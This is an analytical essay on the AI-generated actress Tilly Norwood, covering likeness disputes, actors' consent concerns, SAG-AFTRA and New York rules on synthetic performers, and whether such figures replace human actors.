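Even a victory for copyright owners might do little for actors, because studios usually own the films. In 2015 a US appeals court rejected an actress's claim to own the copyright in her few seconds on screen. British performers do have rights over recordings of their performances, but they commonly sign these over to the producer. A studio could therefore sell a licence to train on a film and pay the cast nothing, unless their contracts required payment. SAG-AFTRA's phrase "without permission or compensation" implies that the permission was the actors' to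 give, which is reasonable as a moral claim but will often be legally false.

### Two women who saw themselves

Briony Monroe, who has mostly appeared in low-budget fantasy and horror films, said in autumn 2025 that Tilly Norwood bore a striking resemblance to her. She pointed to a picture of the character in a medieval setting and to mannerisms in its showreel. She said she was terrified by how little anyone would explain about how Particle6 made it. The company replied that it had developed the character from scratch and had not used her likeness or personal data. In early 2026 The Stage, the British theatre newspaper, reported that she was pursuing a case.

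Stella Hennen, a 20-year-old musician in Nashville, found out about Tilly Norwood when people began sending her pictures of the character. She thought one friend's video was a prank. According to International Business Times UK's *This TikTok Musician Could Be AI Actress Tilly Norwood's Real-Life Double*, Hennen's video comparing their faces had almost 700,000 views. She had meant it as a joke, but after reading the comments she called having an AI double "disturbing and scary" and contacted her management and a lawyer. Van der Velden told Slate that the character did not use Hennen's likeness "in any way" and that the company would never use a performer's likeness without explicit consent and fair compensation.

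Neither woman had announced a court ruling or settlement by early December 2026. Hennen does not appear to have filed a lawsuit.

The resemblance each woman noticed is weak evidence of copying. Millions of people saw the character's face, and many of them were young women with long brown hair, or knew one, so some striking matches were almost certain even if the software had copied nobody. Two unrelated women recognised themselves, as we would expect if the face was built from common features. Close doubles also exist without any software. Marie Claire's *Will the Real Taylor Swift Please Stand Up?* describes a mother of two who looks so much like Swift that the singer's own mother has remarked on it, although make-up and costumes presumably help such impersonators.

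But the company's denial is also hard to verify. Van der Velden can know whether her staff uploaded Monroe's photograph or typed her name, but not whether Monroe's films were in Google's training data or affected the result. Dominic Lees, who researches AI on screen at the University of Reading, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that training data is a "black box" and even the developer doesn't know where a model's output comes from. He thought this increased the legal risk for studios. A weak resemblance wouldn't clear the company either, since someone could start from a woman's photograph and change her hair, eyes and age until few people recognised her.

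Particle6's working records would be much better evidence. One of Hennen's commenters told her to sue and "force them to show their work", and a lawsuit might give her access to prompts, reference pictures and rejected candidates. A photograph of Monroe among the reference pictures would be very damaging. If the records showed that the final face developed gradually from vague prompts, without any real woman's name or picture, copying would look unlikely, though memorisation would remain possible. Researchers could test for memorisation by running the original prompts many times and checking whether strangers who saw the results picked Monroe out of a large set of similar women.

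### What a likeness claim has to prove

In the United States, the usual claim is for breach of the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image and likeness. Withers, an international law firm, says the right is available in roughly 35 states. A claimant generally has to show that someone used her identity for gain without her consent. Sobhanian suggests that actors might sue if their identifiable image or voice appears in the training data. Such a claim seems doubtful, because publicity law has mostly dealt with uses the public can recognise, and viewers of Tilly Norwood cannot see what is in the training data.

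The law can protect more than an exact face. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, to sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig beside a similar board. The robot had no human features, but viewers knew whom it represented. Lindsay Lohan's case against the makers of *Grand Theft Auto V* is closer to Norwood's situation. New York's highest court accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated figure could count as a person's portrait, but ruled against Lohan because the game's character was a generic young woman not recognisable as her.

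Lohan's defeat is discouraging for Monroe and Hennen. Lohan was famous and still could not show that a young woman in a video game was recognisably her, and most people who see Tilly Norwood have never heard of Monroe or Hennen.

Proof that a company wanted a particular person would support a claim that it copied them. In 2024 OpenAI released a ChatGPT voice that sounded much like Scarlett Johansson in *Her*, after she had refused its request to provide one. It withdrew the voice when her lawyers contacted it, though it said it had hired a different actress. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* recalls the dispute. The earlier request made Johansson's suspicion of imitation much more plausible than resemblance alone would have. There is no public evidence that Particle6 ever approached Monroe or Hennen.

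Monroe's position is even harder if she has to rely on English law, which has no freestanding image right. Withers says celebrities have to piece together a case, most often from "passing off", the rule against falsely presenting goods as connected with somebody else. Claimants must show that they have a commercial reputation, that the public was misled and that this harmed them. The singer Dua Lipa, who is suing Samsung in California for putting her picture on television boxes, can point to fans who said her image influenced what they bought. Monroe would probably struggle to show that anyone watched *AI Commissioner* because they thought she had endorsed it.

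Data protection law gives her another way to ask companies what personal data they hold about her. Equity told The Guardian in October 2025 that it might organise its members to make such requests en masse. A request could reveal a stored photograph, but would probably reveal little about how a trained model works. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that data protection rules offer no clear-cut way to stop someone making or selling a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance.

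Both countries were considering reform in 2026. In March a British government report on copyright and AI acknowledged the gaps, and the government agreed to explore a new personality right. By September it had promised to consult on digital replicas, according to *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026). On 30 November The A.V. Club reported that 5,000 Equity members, including Ian McKellen and Olivia Colman, had asked for rights covering their "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness". In Washington, the NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorised copies of their voice or appearance. In June CMS wrote in *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) that the bill had just taken its most significant step yet.

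Equity's proposal would suit Monroe's complaint better than the present law because it covers mannerisms. She would still have to prove that the mannerisms were hers. Actors often pick up gestures from one another, so a court would need a way to decide when a tilt of the head belonged to one of them.

### A young woman who cannot refuse

Jamil made her objection at Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. Rastogi's *Jameela Jamil Criticizes AI Actress, Questions Consent in Sex Scenes* quotes her as calling the character "a teenage-looking girl who can't say no to a type of sex scene". She said the character couldn't argue for more money either, and she found it telling that the company had started with a young woman who looked a certain way. Van der Velden gives the character's age as 24, so "teenage-looking" is Jamil's impression. But her argument doesn't depend on the exact age, since an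 owner could make the character look younger.

If the software has no feelings, putting the character in a sex scene does not violate it, so it is not obvious whom this harms. The Ankler's interviewer was reminded of Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which digital beings gradually develop desires and one is sold for sex. Jamil's words would be literally true of those beings, but there is no good evidence that they are true of Tilly Norwood. To be convincing, Jamil's argument has to rest on harm to real people.

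Actresses are the most obvious candidates. An actress can refuse nudity, ask for changes or demand a higher fee, partly because the producer needs her, and a producer who has a generated alternative needs her less. The harm would fall on women who have had no dealings with Particle6, and it would be greatest for those not famous enough to insist. This part of the argument could be tested by checking contracts to see whether actresses were accepting scenes they would previously have refused, and casting records to see whether producers had replaced those who refused with generated women. So far neither kind of evidence seems to exist.

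Jamil may also have meant, more broadly, that a woman who always agrees is a bad thing to sell. Ahmed, in *AI actress enters a male-dominated world. She’s excited. I’m horrified*, criticises the first sketch on similar grounds, because in it a male executive loves Tilly because "she'll do anything I say". Ahmed notes that Johansson and Natalie Portman, whom Van der Velden named as models for Tilly's career, have both spoken about being sexualised early in their own careers. The worry is that such characters teach viewers to expect the same compliance from women. Studying people before and after they use the interactive version might show whether this happens, but a single sketch is almost no evidence either way.

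When The Ankler raised the executive's line, Van der Velden replied that she came from "a comedy, satire background". The defence has some force, since the sketch mocks the executive. But his reason for liking Tilly was close to Particle6's own sales pitch of a performer who never tires, never ages and belongs entirely to its owner.

A more serious reply is that no fictional character can refuse anything. Novelists put invented women through terrible events, and readers judge how the author handles them. On this view, the character's inability to consent is irrelevant, and critics should object to particular scenes. I think this is right about the character, but it does not answer the argument about actresses, because a character in a novel cannot replace an actress on a film set.

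Van der Velden has also argued that generated performers can be kinder to real ones. In Lisbon she asked the audience to think about when an AI actor might be the more ethical choice, and her interviewer suggested child actors and animals. Far Out's *Tilly Norwood creator claims AI actors are “more ethical” than humans* reports that she made the case again in her Variety essay. Vitrina, a company that sells information about the film industry, summarizes her reasons as the physical risk and intense scrutiny that acting often involves. Generating a sex scene would spare an actress from filming it, which would help her if she was under pressure to agree, but less so if she would have refused anyway or wanted the job.

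She has also told TheWrap that actors with digital twins could work in pyjamas and concentrate on the acting. That might make the work more comfortable, but the audience would still see an idealised woman, and the software would make it easier to demand that ideal.

Van der Velden told The Ankler that the owner of such a character would want to decide whether it appeared nude. That amounts to accepting Jamil's description while promising to use the power well. Van der Velden can refuse a scene on her own behalf when she performs the part through motion capture, but if staff generate the scene from a prompt, the only protections are the company's policy and the limits built into its suppliers' software. She has also said that Tilly might eventually be for sale, and a buyer could have different standards.

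Outsiders can upload a published picture of the character to other video generators as well. Particle6 may be able to object under copyright law, but it would have to find them first. If Monroe and Hennen are right about the resemblance, a sexual video of Tilly Norwood could look like a sexual video of one of them. That would harm them whether or not anyone had copied their photographs.

Asked in September 2026 why it isn't paid, the character replied that its existence was already a reward, according to Celebitchy's *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood on why it isn’t paid* (2026). The answer came from software playing a part, and any income goes to the company. Still, actors already feared being undercut, and it was strange to show them a young woman cheerfully turning down pay.

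### The rules Van der Velden wants

Van der Velden told The Ankler that companies should properly license and pay for training data. Later, in 2026, Particle6's website called for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. Van der Velden also said on Good Morning America that the creative industries should control the guidelines so that technology companies could not impose them.

Van der Velden told Halliwell that Particle6 staff may not upload copyrighted material without consent or refer to copyrighted trademarks in prompts. The company says it makes digital twins of actors only with their explicit consent and fair pay. In her interview with Webb, Van der Velden advised actors to record their movements and license their own avatars. These measures could prevent deliberate copying of someone like Monroe and give actors with a marketable face something to sell, but they do nothing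 for performers whose work has already trained the tools.

When she discusses that past training, she mostly asks people to accept it and move on to "a strong AI policy". She is more protective of her own property, and told Priestley that copyright protects the character's images, videos and voice because of the human effort that went into them, an argument performers could also make about the footage.

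Credit would be harder to arrange than consent. The video for *Take the Lead* credited 18 people who worked on it but nobody whose performances were used to train its tools. Particle6 could not have named those performers, since current generators do not usually record whose work influenced a shot. A shared fund, which the website's statement does not propose, could pay performers without tracing each influence, much as British radio stations pay collective fees for the records they play.

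## How contracts and laws define a synthetic performer

Before SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract talks with the studios, people in the industry expected the union to propose that productions using a generated performer pay into a fund whatever a union member would have earned in the part. Hollywood called the idea the "Tilly tax". The studios refused it, and the two sides settled on a test of "significant additional value" for generated performers in human roles. The test applies only to figures that fit the contract's definition of a synthetic performer. A New York advertising law uses the same term but defines it more broadly.

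### Three definitions

The term entered Hollywood's main screen-acting contract after the 2023 strike. In SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), a synthetic performer is a "digitally-created asset" that meets four conditions:

1. It "is intended to create, and does create, the clear impression" of a human performer, but not of anyone identifiable.
2. It "is not voiced by a natural person".
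3. It is not a digital replica.
4. Nobody has hired a human for the role it plays.

The first condition excludes a cartoon rabbit and, read strictly, a generated woman too badly made to be mistaken for a real one. The second and fourth exclude figures with a human performer behind them, which matters for Tilly Norwood because Van der Velden sometimes acts the part herself.

The 2026 contract keeps nearly the same definition under a shorter name, "Synthetic" (Association of Talent Agents, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*, 2026). The union may have wanted to drop "performer" for the same reason it put Tilly Norwood's name in quotation marks.

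The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created or modified with generative AI "or a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to give the impression of "a human performer who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

| | 2023 studio contract | 2026 studio contract | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
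| Where it applies | Signatory producers' films and series | Signatory producers' films and series | Advertisements |
| Technology | Generative AI | Generative AI | Generative AI or any "software algorithm" |
| Must the figure actually pass for human? | Yes | Yes | No, the intention is enough |
| Does a human voice take it outside the definition? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does hiring a human for the role take it outside? | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
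| What the user must do | Notify the union and bargain | Notify, bargain and show added value | Label the advertisement |

The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The union wants to protect jobs, so it has less reason to object once a producer has hired someone for the role. New York's legislators wanted viewers to know when the person in an advertisement does not exist, and viewers can be mistaken about that even when a human supplied the voice.

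The law firm Cooley points out in *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* that New York's definition can cover a digital human made with traditional effects software and no AI. For example, a car advertisement shown there today would probably need a label if it featured Aki Ross, the heroine of the 2001 *Final Fantasy* film.

### How a digital replica differs

All three definitions exclude a figure that viewers would recognise as a particular person. Such a figure is usually a digital replica, which is covered by different rules because a real performer can give or refuse consent.

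The 2023 contract distinguishes two kinds of digital replica. A producer makes an "employment-based" replica with the performer's physical participation, typically by scanning her, while she works on a film, and then uses it for scenes she did not perform. An "independently created" replica shows a recognisable performer playing a character in a film she was not employed on. A studio that recreated a dead star from old footage would be making the second kind, and would normally need consent from whoever holds the star's rights. The contract makes exceptions for uses protected by the US Constitution's First Amendment, such as parody and docudrama.

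For an employment-based replica, the producer normally has to give 48 hours' notice before the session and get the performer's signed consent. Consent to a new use must include "a reasonably specific description" of it. The producer must also estimate how many days the performer would have worked without the replica. If a producer hires an actress for one day and uses her replica for scenes that would have taken her another nine, the producer generally owes her for those nine days, unless her fee already covers them.

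A synthetic performer has no human original to give consent or be paid, so the contract gives the union a role instead. But if a producer prompts a generator with a performer's name and a facial feature, and the result has that performer's recognisable eyes or mouth, the producer must get her consent and bargain with her, and has no further duty to bargain with the union. This clause would do little for someone like Briony Monroe, who says Tilly Norwood resembles her, because it depends on the wording of the prompt and doesn't cover accidental resemblance.

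The 2026 contract strengthens the rules on replicas. A replica that a studio builds from ordinary footage now has the same protection as one made from a scan. For an independently created replica, producers must pay at least an actor's minimum daily rate, plus residuals, the payments performers receive when a film is shown again. From July 2027, producers will also need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. These changes make replicas more expensive, which might have made synthetic performers more attractive if the contract had not also tightened the rules on synthetic performers.

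New York also passed a companion law that requires consent for many commercial uses of a dead performer's replica, according to *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* by Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic of the law firm Skadden. The law covers only replicas that are "readily identifiable" as the performer, so its consent rule and damages do not apply to an invented woman like Tilly Norwood.

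### What the 2023 contract required

The 2023 contract required a studio to notify SAG-AFTRA if it used a synthetic performer in a human role "in place of a performer who would have been engaged" under the contract. The studio also had to give the union a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". These requirements did not cover non-human characters, which studios had long made on computers without hiring actors.

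The words "if any" let a studio argue that it owed nothing. The contract set no minimum payment. It required studios to bargain in good faith but not to reach an agreement, so the union had no veto. If a studio ignored the rules, the union could take it to arbitration, a private hearing before a decision-maker both sides accept. The arbitrator could award only money and could not block the film's release.

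SAG-AFTRA described its position a little more optimistically in its April 2024 bulletin, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica*. It asked who would get paid "if the union grants consent", although the contract never required the union's consent. It also pointed out that "consideration" is a legal term with a wider meaning than pay, so the union could presumably have asked for a promise to hire more human actors elsewhere in the film. At the time, the union knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers.

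In September 2025, SAG-AFTRA reminded producers of their obligations. The union could have required a studio to talk with it before casting Tilly Norwood, but it could not have forbidden the casting.

The contract was even weaker on training, the union's other complaint. Studios agreed only to hold regular meetings about payment, "if any", for performances used to train generators of synthetic performers. The 2026 contract also requires studios to tell the union when they are paid for licensing performances to an outside company that will train a publicly available AI system on them. The union can then ask for a meeting about the deal, including whether performers should receive a share. Studios still don't have to share the money, and the requirement doesn't cover developers who took footage without a licence.

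### The "Tilly tax" and what replaced it

Talks on the new contract began on 9 February 2026 and broke off on 15 March, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). During the break, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told a labour conference in Washington that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted to limit both digital replicas and synthetic characters, and that the "Tilly tax" was part of the discussion.

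The tax was meant to remove the financial reason for replacing an actor. Suppose a union actor would earn $40,000 for a supporting part and a generated substitute would cost $5,000. A $40,000 tax would raise the cost of the substitute to $45,000, so the human would be cheaper. A director with a strong creative reason could still use the substitute and pay the difference.

Two studio sources told the trade site TheWrap that the payment was a "nonstarter". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, their reason was that the studios disliked writing rules for technology they had not begun to use. But the studios would owe nothing until they used synthetic performers, so the refusal makes more sense if they wanted to keep the option of using them cheaply, or feared setting a precedent for other unions.

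Talks resumed on 27 April and ended in a deal on 2 May. In place of the tax, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agreed that human performers would continue to do the work the contract covers. They said they "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role that a human would otherwise perform, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

The commitment has some force, although "do not intend" sounds weak and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes it as part of a memorandum of understanding. The Association of Talent Agents reports that the union can seek damages in arbitration if a producer breaks any of these commitments, and that the damages can exceed what a human would have earned. The producer has to demonstrate the added value, and the contract sets what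 the association calls a "strict" schedule for notice and bargaining.

The new system could deter a studio more or less than the tax would have, depending on how arbitrators rule. In the example above, the tax would have added a guaranteed $40,000 to the studio's costs. If the studio thought the union had a one-in-four chance of winning, damages would have to reach $160,000 for the average cost to be as high. Legal fees and delay would add to that cost. But a studio confident of its case would expect to pay less than under the tax, and actors would get nothing if the studio won.

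Union members approved the contract in a vote that ended on 4 June. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) puts support at 91.42% of returned ballots. Screen Daily reported turnout of 19.3%, so about 18% of eligible members voted for the contract. It also included pay rises and a merger of two pension funds, so the result is weak evidence of what actors thought of the AI test.

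The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. These agreements usually last three years, and the studios asked for the fourth to make the industry more stable. The union later made AI demands in animation too. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that a new television animation deal expanded protections. Members had ratified the deal by the end of October, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026).

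### Whether anything would pass the test

The union expects few synthetic performers to pass the test, mainly because a producer must show that the synthetic adds significant value over both a human performer in person and a digital replica of that performer.

Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetic performers by describing something too dangerous or physically impossible for a human to do. But a replica can fall off a building as safely as a synthetic can. He saw "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities", and with a replica, a union member gives consent and gets paid. If he is right, the usual justification fails almost every time. He mentioned one case for using a synthetic that might succeed, in which the character is itself synthetic and the producer wants to portray it with synthetic output.

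He also expected notice, bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is quick for a legal dispute but a long time for a production that has already booked its stages and crew.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", which is an obvious weakness. A studio could say that a synthetic lead would bring publicity, or that an unfamiliar face suits the story. It might also argue that saving money on one role lets it spend more on the rest of the film. The union would surely reject that last argument, since the tax was supposed to cancel out the savings, but the published terms do not clearly exclude it.

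Crabtree-Ireland presented the vagueness as an advantage, because a company that cannot predict the arbitrator's decision is taking a risk. This is probably true of a cautious studio with a large budget at stake. But the union faces the same uncertainty, and if it lost an early case, other producers would have a good idea of what they could get away with. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thought the arrangement would let the two sides work through real examples and write more concrete terms into the next contract.

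Some union members wanted tighter limits. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports warnings that studios would face "little constraint", and objections to a four-year term when AI was changing so fast. The union cannot call a strike over synthetic performers until 2030. The length of the term may be the most serious objection, because the union won the first AI terms by striking in 2023, and generated video could improve a lot before it can strike again.

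### New York's label for advertisements

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the advertising law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. An advertiser who produces or creates an advertisement containing a synthetic performer must "conspicuously disclose" that fact. The duty applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" of it, so a shop that used a generated photograph of a customer without knowing it was generated would not have broken the law. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

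The penalties are small for a national brand, and nobody yet knows how to count violations, a problem the law firm Croke Fairchild discusses in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). If a company ran ten unlabelled versions of an advertisement, the penalty could be $1,000 for the whole campaign or $46,000 if each version counted as a separate violation. Counting each broadcast would make it much higher. The law does not expressly let viewers or actors sue, so Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to enforce it.

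Advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and other "expressive works" are exempt if the performer's use in the advertisement is consistent with its use in the work. A trailer can therefore show a generated character from the film without a label. The law also exempts audio advertisements and the use of AI solely to translate a human performer. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that only carry an advertisement are not responsible for it.

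The knowledge requirement gives companies a reason not to keep careful records of how they made their pictures, because those records make them more likely to have the knowledge that triggers the duty. Croke Fairchild still recommends keeping records, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court. The original bill would also have counted what an advertiser's agents or employees knew, but legislators removed those words. It is therefore unclear whether the duty applies when a junior designer knows that a model is computer-generated but the marketing director does not.

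The law's future is uncertain too. Hours after Hochul signed it, the White House issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Advertisers might also argue that a required label violates the First Amendment. At the end of August 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against the law and no guidance from the attorney general.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union's labelling rules cover more than advertising. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Croke Fairchild notes. Companies that supply AI generators must mark their output so that software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. In an obviously fictional or satirical work, the disclosure can be discreet so that it doesn't spoil the viewing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the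 market more time to add their marks, so this requirement may start later for some older tools.

The EU AI Act's deepfake rule may not cover every clip of Tilly Norwood. The Act defines a deepfake as realistic content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clip of her in an invented room might not qualify if she resembles no real person, but a clip of her on the set of a real chat show probably would, because the place exists. The Act also requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. That requirement covers the live version of Tilly Norwood, though few people who queue to meet her at a technology conference would think she is human.

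British performers had no collective AI terms in film and television when Van der Velden spoke in Zurich. In November 2026 Equity announced what it called the first such protections, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*. By then Equity had been condemning Tilly Norwood for more than a year without a British equivalent of SAG-AFTRA's notice rule to invoke. Collective terms bind the producers who use them, and a rule about scanning actors would not by itself restrain a company that generates its whole cast.

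The Canadian union ACTRA has campaigned for performers to have the right to consent, be paid and keep control when AI uses their work. It negotiates its own agreements with producers, so a Hollywood studio filming with a Canadian cast in Toronto would have to check ACTRA's terms as well as the studio's US obligations.

### *Misaligned*, made outside the contract

Particle6 is developing its own film, *Misaligned*, in London. SAG-AFTRA's studio contract covers the producers on the lists attached to it and others that agree to its terms. Particle6 has not announced that it has agreed to those terms. Unless it agrees, it can cast Tilly Norwood in the lead without notifying the union or showing that the character adds anything.

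This could change if Particle6 wants American actors in other parts. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work, even abroad, for producers who have not signed one of its contracts. Tom Conti asked the character on television whether the rest of the cast was human, and under this rule the answer has legal consequences. To hire a SAG-AFTRA member, Particle6 would probably have to sign a contract, and the union could then raise the use of a synthetic performer in the lead role.

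Even so, Particle6 would have a good argument that *Misaligned*, which has annoyed many actors, is one of the few uses the union's test would allow. The bargaining rules concern human roles, and Tilly Norwood plays a version of itself in the film, an AI character that loses its guardrails. The role also closely matches Crabtree-Ireland's example of a synthetic character in synthetic form.

An American studio could also buy and distribute the finished film. The purchase would probably not trigger the rules, because they apply to a producer who uses a synthetic performer where it would otherwise have engaged a human one, and a distributor of a finished film does not engage a cast. It would be less clear whether the rules applied if the studio had paid for the film from the start and controlled the casting.

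### A studio that licenses the character

Suppose a major studio pays Particle6 to use Tilly Norwood as the heroine's sister in an ordinary drama. The studio is a signatory to the contract, and the sister is a human role. Licensing the character from a company outside the contract would not remove the studio's duty, because that duty falls on the producer who uses the character.

The studio might argue that Tilly Norwood does not meet the definition. A synthetic must give the "clear impression" of being a natural performer, and Tilly is famous for being AI-generated. If everyone in the cinema knows that the sister is generated, a lawyer could say that no such impression exists. This reading would have the strange result of exempting the best-known synthetic performers from rules that their fame helped to inspire. An arbitrator would more likely consider whether the figure on the screen looks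 human.

The studio would then have to notify SAG-AFTRA, bargain with it, and explain what Tilly Norwood adds that neither an actress nor her digital replica could. Its best answer would be publicity. The union could reply that curiosity about the casting doesn't add value to the film, or that the novelty would soon wear off. A more promising approach would be to rewrite the sister as an android, since the part might then no longer count as a human role. But the union could object if the android behaved exactly like a human sister and the script had changed only after the casting.

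If the talks failed and the studio went ahead, the union could seek damages. Nothing in the published terms suggests that it could stop the film.

### A version with a human behind it

If the studio hires a woman to voice the character, the character no longer counts as a synthetic performer under the 2023 wording. SAG-AFTRA confirmed this reading in its 2024 bulletin, and the 2026 definition keeps the exclusion. The character is not a digital replica either, as long as nobody can recognise the woman in it. It is legally closer to a cartoon character with a human voice, and the studio would not have to pass the value test.

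This looks like a serious loophole. A studio could record an actress in a booth for two days and generate a performance that would have taken another actress three weeks on camera. The union would still gain something, since a human would get a job on union terms. But the job would be shorter, and the studio would need no special permission to generate the face and body.

The position is less certain if software supplies the voice and a human supplies the movements, as Van der Velden did in *Take the Lead*. Carter, in *SAG-AFTRA Strike 2023 Summary of Agreed Terms*, treats a figure performed by a human through performance capture as outside the definition. The contract does not mention capture there, but the fourth condition also excludes the figure if the studio has employed the performer in the role. Casting Networks' *What You Need to Know About the New SAG-AFTRA Agreement* says that the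 2023 contract also recognised performance capture as covered work. Its definition of that work includes "facial emotional expressions and body movements" in a dramatic performance under a director, which fits Van der Velden's method well.

A studio that employed Van der Velden to act as Tilly Norwood would be hiring an actress whose appearance is digitally altered. If the studio only licensed finished footage from Particle6, it might have no employment arrangement with her, and the character could count as synthetic if its voice were generated. Two identical scenes could therefore fall under different rules because the employment arrangements differed. The contract also does not define how much of a human voice must remain after software alters it, so a voice changed beyond recognition is similarly hard to classify.

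### A phone advertisement in New York

If a phone company showed New Yorkers an advertisement in which Tilly Norwood takes a selfie, New York's law would almost certainly apply. The figure looks human, is used to sell a product, and resembles no identifiable performer if Particle6 is right about how it made the face. The company would also find it hard to deny knowing that the figure it had licensed was synthetic.

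It would therefore need a label such as "AI-generated performer" in the advertisement itself, and could not rely on viewers recognising the character. Croke Fairchild thinks the main responsibility probably lies with the advertised brand, not with an agency or production company that made the advertisement. The phone company could still require Particle6 to share the cost of any mistake. It is unclear whether the law covers an advertisement made in London, but a company targeting New York would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

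Hiring a voice actress would not remove the duty to label an advertisement, because New York's definition depends on what viewers see. Using Van der Velden's movements probably would not remove it either. Croke Fairchild notes that the definition excludes a captured performer who remains recognisable, but Tilly Norwood's face is meant to replace Van der Velden's. The same character could therefore fall outside SAG-AFTRA's test for a synthetic performer in a film but still need a label in an advertisement.

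The phone company might also have obligations to the union. SAG-AFTRA has a separate contract with advertisers. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025) says it was reached without a strike. DLA Piper (2025) lists a 48-hour notice rule among the contract's terms on digital replicas. Croke Fairchild warns that its provisions on synthetic performers are in some respects stricter than New York's law. TheWrap refers to a "Tilly Tax" that will discourage the use of synthetic performers in commercials, which suggests that advertising has some version of the payment the film studios refused.

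A label would not excuse false claims. If the character posed as a satisfied customer who had owned the phone for a year, the advertisement could break federal rules against fake testimonials. Under the exemption for films, a trailer for *Misaligned* needs no label, but the exemption would not help much with a phone advertisement that uses the film's title and star, because its main purpose is to sell the phone.

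## Whether generated characters replace actors

Actors fear that producers will use generated figures instead of hiring people. In the strict sense, replacement means that a generated figure gets a role that would have gone to a person. People also use the word when a generated figure fills a role that nobody would have paid a person to play, so no actor loses a job, and when an actor keeps a role but earns less because the producer has a cheaper alternative.

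Suppose a coffee company's advertisement shows a generated woman drinking from its cup. If the company would otherwise have hired a model, the software replaced her. If it would have photographed the cup alone, nobody lost work. If it hired the model but paid her half her usual fee, she kept the job but lost income. We need to know what the producer would have done without the software to judge a claim about replacement, and the finished advertisement rarely shows that.

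### The argument and its missing step

The case for expecting replacement has three premises:

1. Generated figures cost less than actors.
2. They are good enough for the role.
3. Contracts and laws permit producers to use them.
4. So producers will hire fewer actors.

Hume draws this conclusion for entry- and mid-level actors in particular, and adds that work in make-up, costume, lighting and set design would shrink too. The third premise holds for most producers outside SAG-AFTRA's contracts.

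The argument also holds only if cheaper production doesn't increase output enough to leave actors with as many roles as before. Van der Velden disputes this and predicts a three-fold increase in production, according to Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash*. If the number of roles also tripled, actors would have more work than before as long as generated figures took less than two-thirds of the new total. Predicting the effect on actors therefore requires an estimate of the generated share as well as of growth.

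### What the savings claims cover

Particle6 advertises "up to 90% cost reduction" on one page of its website and up to 80% on another. In April 2025, Drop Media's *You Won't Need a Crew to Make a Hit Show* put Particle6's savings at 60%. Van der Velden told Priestley that AI usually takes "about half the time, half the cost". Particle6 has published no accounts that would let outsiders check these figures. The 80% and 90% figures are maximums, and half is probably closer to what a client should expect.

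Van der Velden told The Ankler how she gets to a 50% saving on a traditional film or series. Her team picks out the shots on the list that AI could make, such as establishing shots and shots of animals. She said this leaves more money and time for the scenes with actors. The saving is real if the generated shots are usable. But it comes from spending less on travel, crew and animal handlers, so it is weak evidence that a generated actor is cheaper than a human one.

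*AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) lists savings on performers' salaries, scheduling and insurance, but also costs that a budget might leave out, including boycotts, union disputes and damage to a studio's reputation.

Particle6's own productions needed a lot of labour. The two-minute sketch of July 2025 took Van der Velden about a month, and The Ankler's interviewer said 15 people created the character. Ground News' *Creator of AI Actress Tilly Norwood Responds to Fears*, an aggregator's summary, puts the cost of creating the character at $60,000. The company then credited 18 people on one music video. When it announced *Misaligned*, it said that AI could support premium films "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time", according to Prothom Alo's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film*.

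That is very different from what Van der Velden told Drop Media in April 2025, when she said one person would soon be able to make a £50 million film in a bedroom. She may eventually be right. But the company had a reason to stress savings when it was looking for clients, and it has a reason to stress how much work its films take now that it wants credit for employing people.

### Pricing a day's work

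A generated performance would be cheaper than an actor's if it cost less than roughly $24 per second of finished screen time. Until the end of June 2026, SAG-AFTRA's minimum for an actor hired by the day on a studio production was $1,246. This estimate assumes that pension, health and payroll costs add 25%, for a total of about $1,558, and that the day produces 64 seconds of finished screen time.

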